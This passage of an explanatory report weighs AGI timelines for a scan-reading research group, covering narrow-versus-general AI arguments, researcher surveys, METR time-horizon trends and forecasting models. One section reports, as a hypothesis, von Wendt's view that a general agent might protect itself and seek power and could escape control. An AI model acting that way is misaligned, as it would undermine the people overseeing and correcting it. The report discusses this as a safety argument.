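The scan group would face a more awkward problem if somebody built SAI. The hospital could give the system a few thousand labelled images, and it would quickly become a better scan specialist than the group's model. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialised systems, but their ideal system would do the specialising itself. To keep its place, a research group would then have to offer something else, such as the images or the tests.

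### Building AI is quicker than using it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, with large effects spread over decades. Goldfeder and colleagues describe this as a third camp, separate from those who expect disaster and those who expect something close to utopia. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the applications people build with them, and adoption, when organisations change how they work to use those applications. A breakthrough in methods can happen in a month, but applications and adoption tend to be slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

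Suppose a general system arrives tomorrow that reads scans perfectly in its maker's tests. A hospital would still have to check the system on its own patients and machines, connect it to its records, satisfy a regulator and decide who is responsible for the system's errors. However capable the system is, if the regulator wants to know how patients are doing two years later, the study will take two years.

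Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology analyst Selina Xu made a related argument about national policy in the New York Times in 2025. They argued that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI, whose arrival date is uncertain, and that the United States should focus more on applying the AI it already has. Otherwise, they warned, the country could fall behind China, where companies and officials were putting more effort into practical uses.

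Some evidence suggests that benefits lag behind capability. In a November 2026 CNBC interview, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, Marcus cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers that pointed to limited productivity gains so far. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict a slow start, but the early years of a technology that later spread very fast would look the same, so the study does little to distinguish their view from its rivals.

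People who expect rapid change can fairly reply that the first important user of human-level AI will be the company that built it. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to let AI write its code or choose its experiments. If AI speeds up AI research, it could become far more capable while hospitals are still testing an old version.

*The future will be weirder than that* gives a more extreme answer. Its author sees only two plausible futures. Either AI progress slows down, because it hits a natural limit or people choose to stop, or superintelligence transforms everything, with digital minds and swarms of machines around the sun. On this view, AGI would replace human judgement as well as labour, so it would also take over the work of getting new technology into use. That could remove a lot of delays, such as the time spent writing software and preparing applications to regulators.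 It couldn't make a two-year patient study finish in a week, though the author would presumably say that an AI able to simulate the patients wouldn't need the study.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weakens both the arrival and replacement premises, because the date that matters to the scan group becomes the date its hospital can use the new system. But the argument mainly supports applied work, which doesn't have to include building a specialised model. The group could spend its three years testing a rented general system on local patients, and Schmidt and Xu would probably be just as satisfied.

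### Narrow systems are safer

The last group agrees with the AI companies that general AI could be extraordinarily powerful, and wants people to build narrow systems for that reason. Karl von Wendt makes this argument in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay written soon after a 2023 open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. He accepts that a self-improving AGI could do everything a collection of narrow systems could, and more. But he thinks nobody knows how to control one, and doubts that anyone ever will. He argues that above some level of intelligence, an AGI with the wrong goals would do so much harm that its expected value is hugely negative, so people should get what they can from narrow AI instead.

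Von Wendt thinks narrow AI is safer because it doesn't need a general picture of the world that includes itself. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without one, so he doesn't expect it to protect itself or seek power. A general agent might do both, because survival and power help with almost any goal. He also thinks narrow systems are enough for an excellent future. Machines such as cars and planes are each limited to particular jobs, but our whole collection of them would look like magic to someone from the seventeenth century. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* adds suggestions such as space travel, longer lives and using prediction markets to help approve new drugs. Some of these hardly need AI at all, so they are better evidence that AGI isn't the only route to a good future than that narrow AI research is worth doing.

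A commenter on von Wendt's essay compared AGI to stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue but are especially likely to cause cancer. An adult body has more than 30 trillion cells but keeps only about 200,000 stem cells in reserve. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find that safe ratio, though, and nobody knows whether a similar ratio exists for AI.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, argues more precisely that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, wide generality and the autonomy to act without supervision. In his view, developers could leave out at least one of these and still build very capable tools. A highly intelligent system that only reads scans would be acceptable because it is narrow, and a general assistant might be acceptable if people kept it under close control.

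Von Wendt acknowledges that narrow AI could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or run a police state. He also acknowledges that many narrow systems working together might behave like one AGI or leave people dependent on a world they no longer understand, and that building them separately might cost more. He still thinks these problems are more manageable than those of AGI, because controlling narrow AI mostly means controlling the people who use it.

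With the kind of harness Marcus likes, a developer can turn a general model that only answers questions into an agent by putting it in a loop with some tools. If the step is that easy, leaving autonomy out of a general model gives little protection once other people can get hold of it. Leaving out generality is safer, because a model that only reads scans can do little else, even in a loop.

LeCun is not worried that AI will cause human extinction, and he calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, deluded (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Two of the best-known defences of specialised AI contradict each other. LeCun thinks today's general models are too limited to threaten humanity, while von Wendt wrote that AGI might be achievable within a few years.

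For someone who expects AGI soon, the main trouble with von Wendt's plan is that it works only if nearly everyone follows it. The scan group can build a perfectly safe model without delaying AGI. Refusing to build AGI makes sense for a government or a group of leading companies that could agree to stop together. A single research group with the same fear has more reason to do the safety and policy work that Sohl-Dickstein recommended. A scan specialist who stays out of general AI can avoid adding to the danger, which is a reason to prefer scans to AGI research but doesn't show that scans are the best use of the next three years.

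### If arrival in 2028 were certain

If everyone knew that human-level AI would arrive in 2028, LeCun and Marcus would have to give up their main argument. They might still expect human-level AI to come from world models or hybrid systems, but they could no longer tell the scan group that it had plenty of time.

If human-level AI were close, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wouldn't need to change their minds, because their argument never depended on it being far off. They would ask which definition of human-level AI the system was going to meet, and who had chosen that definition. Goldfeder and colleagues could still expect specialised systems to beat general ones at particular tasks, but if the new AI could learn quickly, they would have less reason to expect people to build specialised systems.

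Narayanan and Kapoor would have to revise their view of how fast AI methods advance, but could still expect hospitals to take years to catch up. They might advise the group to move from building a model to preparing data and trials for whatever arrives. Schmidt and Xu could no longer argue from an uncertain date, but their argument about putting AI to use would remain.

Von Wendt and Aguirre argue for building narrow tools instead of human-level AI. Their case becomes more urgent if human-level AI is certain to arrive in 2028 unless somebody stops it. If nobody can stop it, narrow AI is no longer an alternative, and they would have good reason to spend the remaining time on controlling human-level AI.

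## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels say

AI researchers as a group are far from certain about 2028. AI Impacts, which defined HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, has surveyed them four times. In the latest survey, published in September 2026, their combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. Automating every occupation sounds like nearly the same thing, but they didn't give it an even chance until 2098. The scan group could use this one survey to support either stopping or carrying on.

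### Four rounds of the same survey

Researchers answered the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. About 10% (2,052 people) replied. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round.

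| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Published figures for the same survey round sometimes differ by a year or more. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives 2059, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the next round, gives 2060. These differences are much smaller than the others in this survey.

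The forecast date for HLMI moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, with ChatGPT released in between, and another five years earlier in the year after that.

Some of the movement may come from AI Impacts asking different people. In 2016 it invited only researchers who had published at two conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21% of the 1,634 people contacted replied. The best check is to ask the same people twice, as a separate survey did in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the 2016 respondents who answered again had moved their combined date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076, after three years of rapid progress in deep learning. Researchers whom the 2019 survey contacted for the first time gave 2060, for a slightly looser definition.

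Estimates near 2042 are not new. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier poll that used a less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median estimate was an even chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075.

### How the answers become one date

AI Impacts calculates the date from a curve, which it builds from survey answers given in a quite different form. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw data from the 2023 round to see how much the method affected the date.

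Each respondent gives three probabilities, each paired with a year, such as a 10% chance of HLMI within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within fifty. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points to estimate a probability for any year, then averages the probabilities for each year across respondents. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

If three respondents' curves gave HLMI a 95%, 40% and 15% chance of arriving by 2045, the average would be 50% and the headline date would be 2045, even though none of the three curves puts the chance at 50%. If AI Impacts had used the median instead, the figure for 2045 would be 40% and the headline date would be later.

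Adamczewski found a flaw in the first step. AI Impacts uses gamma distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable settings, which generally can't pass through three points. In one bad case, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of it not arriving by then from one in ten to one in 5,000. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though, and the combined result barely changed when he used curves that pass through all three points.

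The second step matters more. With an average, a minority who are very confident of early arrival can raise the early part of the curve, and a minority who think HLMI will never come can lower the later part. The median reduces both effects and gives a narrower range of dates. Adamczewski uses the median but has very low confidence that it's an improvement. Averaging the years instead wouldn't work, because a few enormous answers distort the result. Asked when HLMI would have an even chance of having arrived, the median respondent said in 20 years, but the average answer was 1,310 years.

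His other big change was to combine the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations, giving each equal weight. The resulting curve for 2023 reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The original HLMI curve reaches the same levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. He would prefer people to quote the 20% and 80% dates and leave out the 50% date.

He also wants published charts to show how far respondents disagree, and he is much more confident about this change. On his combined measure, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The original charts included a narrow band that showed how precisely AI Impacts had estimated the average, but casual readers could easily take it for the spread of opinion. With so many respondents, the estimate of the average is very precise however much they disagree.

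### Why the wording can move the date by decades

The AI Impacts survey has two large framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by the way a question is asked.

Forecasts depend partly on whether a survey asks for a probability or a year. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half the respondents to each question estimated the chance that a milestone would arrive within a given number of years (the "fixed-years" framing). The other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability ("fixed-probabilities"). Someone with a settled view should give matching answers to both. Both groups were given the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but their answers differed. Among those asked for a year, the median estimate for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, or 2043. Among those asked for a probability, the median chance within 20 years was only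 30%, and it didn't reach 50% until 40 years, or 2063.

The second effect, from asking about occupations instead of tasks, is much larger. In the 2024 round, it moved the date from 2042 to 2098, a difference of 56 years. The gap was wider in earlier rounds. In 2023 the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI, and in 2022 it was 2164, more than a century after.

These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is a set of tasks, and once machines can do each task, combining those abilities might take a little longer at most. Slow adoption can't explain the gap either, since respondents to both questions were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury.

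AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though it thinks differences in definition and framing contribute. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science will continue without major disruption, and respondents consider several particular occupations before the question about all occupations. Thinking about a surgeon or a truck driver may bring to mind obstacles that people overlook when they read "every task". If so, the later date might be the more thoughtful one, though it might be less thoughtful if people focus on a single job that seems impossible to automate and forget that AI researchers could be among the workers replaced.

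The answers about occupations also split into two camps. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who gave probabilities near 0% and another near 100%, so a single date in the middle represents neither group. The average curve in the 2023 round doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because enough people think that full automation will take an extremely long time or never happen.

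Wording doesn't always matter this much. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction in four different ways, according to its *FAQ*. The median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. Respondents seem to have had steadier views about whether AI might be disastrous than about when it would arrive.

The 56-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is about three times as large as the change in the HLMI date since 2016. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the date AI researchers expect is choosing the forecast for tasks over the later one for occupations, as most people do. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level performance, of which six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

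The shift towards earlier forecasts is better supported than any particular date. Between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, the forecast date for automating occupations moved 66 years earlier, so the shift isn't limited to the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Its size varies with the question asked.

The scan group can avoid some of these problems by ignoring the headline date. The survey also asked some respondents for the chance of HLMI within ten years, which is much closer to what the group needs to know. In 2023 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, with the middle 70% of answers ranging from 0% to 50%. A 10% chance over ten years probably means a few per cent over a three-year project, so the group could treat early HLMI as one risk among several. If the chance is 50%, it should plan for the possibility from the first day. Respondents who were asked for years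 instead expected HLMI sooner, with a median of five years for a 10% chance. Neither median makes HLMI likely before the group finishes, although many individual researchers would disagree.

### A panel that includes professional forecasters

Knowing how AI systems work doesn't necessarily make AI researchers good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to address this by including superforecasters. Its experts include economists and policy specialists as well as technical researchers.

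In the panel's eighth wave (April and May 2026), the Institute asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, by its demanding 90th-percentile standard for non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Those years are later than they look, because they leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Imagine an expert who gives exactly the median answers. She thinks there's an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and that if it comes, it is as likely as not to come by 2050. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. Her even-chance date, the figure to compare with AI Impacts' 2042, must be later than 2050. (The median answers to two questions may come from different people, so this is only a rough conversion.)

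This panel's definition leaves out jobs such as plumbing and surgery, which HLMI includes, and its members answered sixteen months after the AI Impacts respondents, when AI was considerably better. Both differences could have made its date earlier, but the 90th percentile is a high standard, and most panellists also have to agree that AI has met it. If they argue about the last few occupations for years, the official date will be late, and a general system could overtake the scan model long before then.

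The dates 2047 and 2050 are close, which is some reason to think the experts' date isn't just a result of asking AI specialists, since superforecasters mostly built their records on world events. But both groups may be relying on the same public evidence, so they could both be wrong for the same reason. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP forecasts. For 2030, the experts thought generative AI could assist with 18% of American working hours, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

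### Doubts about scaling

Some surveys ask researchers how AGI could be built, and people often treat the answers as evidence of when it might be built. In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 researchers, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Most also thought that designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits should come before pursuing AGI directly.

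The answer about priorities supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want the field to have better goals than AGI. It doesn't show that researchers prefer narrow systems, because a general assistant could also have an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. The answer about scaling supports LeCun and Marcus less than it seems to, because someone can think that current approaches will fail and still expect a better one next year. The question was also about the approaches of 2025, which the companies have since changed.

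A small poll from October 2026 shows that some researchers combine these views. The website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Just over half (52.4%, or 54 people) thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 68 people. Because there were only 103 respondents, at least 19 must have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

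The poll's forecast dates are far earlier than those from AI Impacts or LEAP. Cybernews used a looser definition of AGI, which required a system to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Its respondents had also seen two more years of progress. But the sample was only 103 people, and researchers with unreviewed preprints could take part. The poll is better evidence that people can hold both beliefs than that two-thirds of researchers expect AGI by 2031.

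### Who didn't answer

Nine out of ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply, which would bias the results if their views differed from those of the people who did. For example, if respondents gave HLMI a 20% chance by some year, on average, and the others would have given it 10%, the average for everyone invited would be 11%. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't fix this if the same sort of people kept replying.

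Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take part in the 2023 round but declined after reading it. He complained that many of the questions came from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He objected to the questions about risk, but because he declined the whole survey, he didn't give a date for HLMI either. If people who find talk of extinction far-fetched also tend to expect HLMI later, their absence makes the survey's dates too early. AI Impacts replied that its four versions of the extinction question gave similar answers, but this can't settle the matter because everyone who answered had agreed to take part.

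The shortage of staff from frontier companies, which build the most capable models, probably pushes the dates the other way. These companies now publish less at the six venues, so AI Impacts thinks their researchers are underrepresented. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, reports that academics were more sceptical than frontier company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively fast. Of the 25, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. If they are right, academics will be making forecasts without having seen the best systems. Company researchers know more, but they work among people who have staked their careers, and often a good deal of money, on rapid progress. Surveying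 more of them would probably bring the dates forward without necessarily making them more accurate.

The answers are also old. The 2024 respondents had never used GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra, and the LEAP panellists answered about four months before Astra came out. Given the jump between 2022 and 2023, a survey today might give a much earlier date than 2042. But the returning researchers in 2019 moved their date fourteen years later after three years of progress, and the LEAP experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents despite having seen better systems.

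## Forecasts from trends, prediction sites and laboratory leaders

Forecasters can calculate a date for human-level AI by measuring how fast AI is improving, choosing the level it has to reach, and working out when it will get there. These dates are usually much earlier than those from surveys, as are the dates given on prediction sites and by the heads of AI companies in interviews.

### From a trend to a date

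The best-known trend is in the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that shows the model's chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It isn't the time the AI spends working, since AI models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

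*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months.

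In May 2026, METR added its first time-horizon reading at around 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A year of human work is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it. That would take 28 months if each doubling took four months, or 49 months if each took seven. Counting from May 2026, a year-long horizon would arrive in September 2028 or June 2030.

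Errors in the starting point have a fairly small effect on trend forecasts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for uncertain task lengths could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is plausible. A 30% reduction sets the trend back by half a doubling, or two months at the faster rate.

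The choice of threshold can matter more, and it is mostly guesswork. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used to think an Automated Coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) would need an 80% time horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which moved his forecast date about six months earlier. He and his colleagues aren't sure that any particular horizon would be enough.

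### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current set take people eight hours or longer. Once a model can do most of those, its estimated time horizon depends on a few results. This was already a problem with Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, or nearly four doublings. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The trend may have continued since then, but METR can't tell with those tasks.

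Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would mostly measure performance on software tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can mark, while many jobs involve other people and goals that change. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new contractor does in a day than to what an experienced employee does. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models used a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models saw poorly. If those horizons also double every four months, they are about two years behind the software horizons. Reading scans is a different visual task, so the scan group can't just add two years to every date, but it shouldn't assume that progress in software carries over.

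Critics also object to METR's sample and its success threshold. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says a 50% success rate is a low bar because reliability has been these models' main problem, and he asks for horizons at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects that horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. METR may be right about the trend, but a model that succeeds only half the time is too unreliable for a hospital, even if it can handle long tasks.

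The writer Ramez Naam raises a stronger objection, based on figures that companies have released about their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an increase he made to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. An expert who knows the code might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which explains part of the difference but still leaves a factor of three or four.

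If OpenAI's horizon stayed 33 times shorter but grew at the same rate, it would be only five doublings, or 20 months, behind. Naam says the horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted, which would delay the date much further. But five months is short, and researchers may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

### How the AI Futures model works

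The AI Futures Project's model projects effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for better software. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The forecast also depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Nobody can measure that directly, so the forecasters estimate it from a trend they call an anchor. At first, they used only the time horizon. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added coding uplift and revenue as anchors.

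Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track how far the figure is above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That gives a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

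The estimate of present uplift has a large effect on the forecast date. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while the average in an Anthropic staff survey was 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, the forecast is spring 2030 for an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

For the revenue anchor, the forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on this index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess the company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company sets aside for customers.

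The model then adds a feedback loop. As AI takes over more of the coding, the company improves its software faster, so effective compute grows faster and the next AI is better at coding. Later, AI also takes over research taste, the skill of choosing what to try, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The forecasters then extend the model to TED-AI, their milestone for desk work in general. The August version slowed this loop slightly, because a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better training method.

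Each forecaster adjusts the model's result by hand. Eli Lifland moves his dates later because the model may contain mistakes and doesn't treat training data as a separate limit. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The adjusted forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were very wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

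Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three anchors, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the forecasters admit they may have been unconsciously trying to confirm what they already believed. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached the same date.

### Revisions since April 2025

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI passes human level in the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. One of them introduced it in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. His and Lifland's medians have since moved later and then earlier.

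| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR, a harder milestone | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to help less with AI research before it could do all the coding. In April they moved their dates earlier after METR's new task set showed faster growth. Their August changes were smaller, and by then they judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

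The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had just reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expected SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

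They calculated the new SAR date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running the AI Futures model many times, and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if those futures must also have had a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

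Discarding futures that don't fit new evidence is reasonable if the model is basically sound. But Kokotajlo's version discards more than 96% of them, and an unlikely result can also mean that the model is wrong. The forecasters tried to work out why they had been surprised but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Most of their new evidence also comes from one company, Anthropic. It is good evidence that progress there was faster than they had expected, but weaker evidence for any particular month in 2027.

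Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nobody had something close to one by the end of 2028. He warns that when growth is accelerating, a slight misjudgment of its rate can make the predicted date wrong by a wide margin.

The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although the forecasters want companies and governments to do so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for a voluntary slowdown, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The scan group needs a forecast that accounts for a possible slowdown. If it accepted a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 without a slowdown, and thought there was a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough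 to prevent that, its estimate would be 35%.

### Prediction sites

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. In late October 2026, its median date for the first "weakly general" AI system was 3 September 2027, with roughly 1,800 people forecasting. Its median date for the first "general" system was 8 November 2030, with roughly 1,900 people forecasting.

These names make the questions sound broader than they are. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four things a weakly general system has to do:

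- pass a Turing test (convince judges that it is human) hard enough for an old chatbot competition, the Loebner Prize, at its silver level
- score at least 90% on a set of language questions that need everyday knowledge
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge

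For the "general" question, one system has to pass every test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another prediction site, describes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and sound and try to expose the AI. Longterm Wiki adds that the system needs robotic skills, which TED-AI doesn't require, and high scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and APPS, a set of programming problems. None of the tests involves reading a medical scan, so a system could pass them all and still be useless to the scan group. A system that reads scans superbly could also fail the robotics test.

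The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. In February 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By the end of October 2025, it was June 2033, according to the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A copy of the general AI question page saved by Longterm Wiki in February 2026 gives April 2033. The median then moved more than two years earlier, to November 2030, which is still seven months later than in February 2025. The date for weakly general AI changed much less, from October 2027 to September 2027 in a year.

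The middle half of Metaculus's combined forecast for the first general system runs from March 2028 to October 2036. A three-year project starting in November 2026 would end between the 25% point and the median, so the chance that the system arrives before the project ends is roughly 40%. For weakly general AI, the range begins in September 2026, which had already passed, so the forecasters were giving about a one-in-four chance that a system good enough to qualify already existed.

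### Heads of AI companies

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has brought his AGI forecast forward within a year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away (2030 to 2035). In May 2026 he suggested about 2030, or possibly sooner, and in October he said two to three years (2028 to 2029). Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with AI agents. In April, though, he had said that researchers still had to solve continual learning, memory and unreliable reasoning, so his new forecast requires them to do so within about three years.

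TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects other leaders' forecasts from early in the year. The Indian Express reports OpenAI's target.

| Who | Said in | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AGI | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 |
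| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | February to August 2027 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AGI | End of 2026, if xAI can build enough infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Reported in November 2026 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |

OpenAI's date is a target for its own product, which resembles the AI Futures Project's SAR more than AGI. Suleyman's forecast allows for AI failing at some professions, so it might hold for accountants but not for radiologists. Only the Hassabis and OpenAI forecasts in this table were made in autumn 2026, and the other forecasters may have changed their minds since making theirs.

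### Why these dates are earlier than the surveys'

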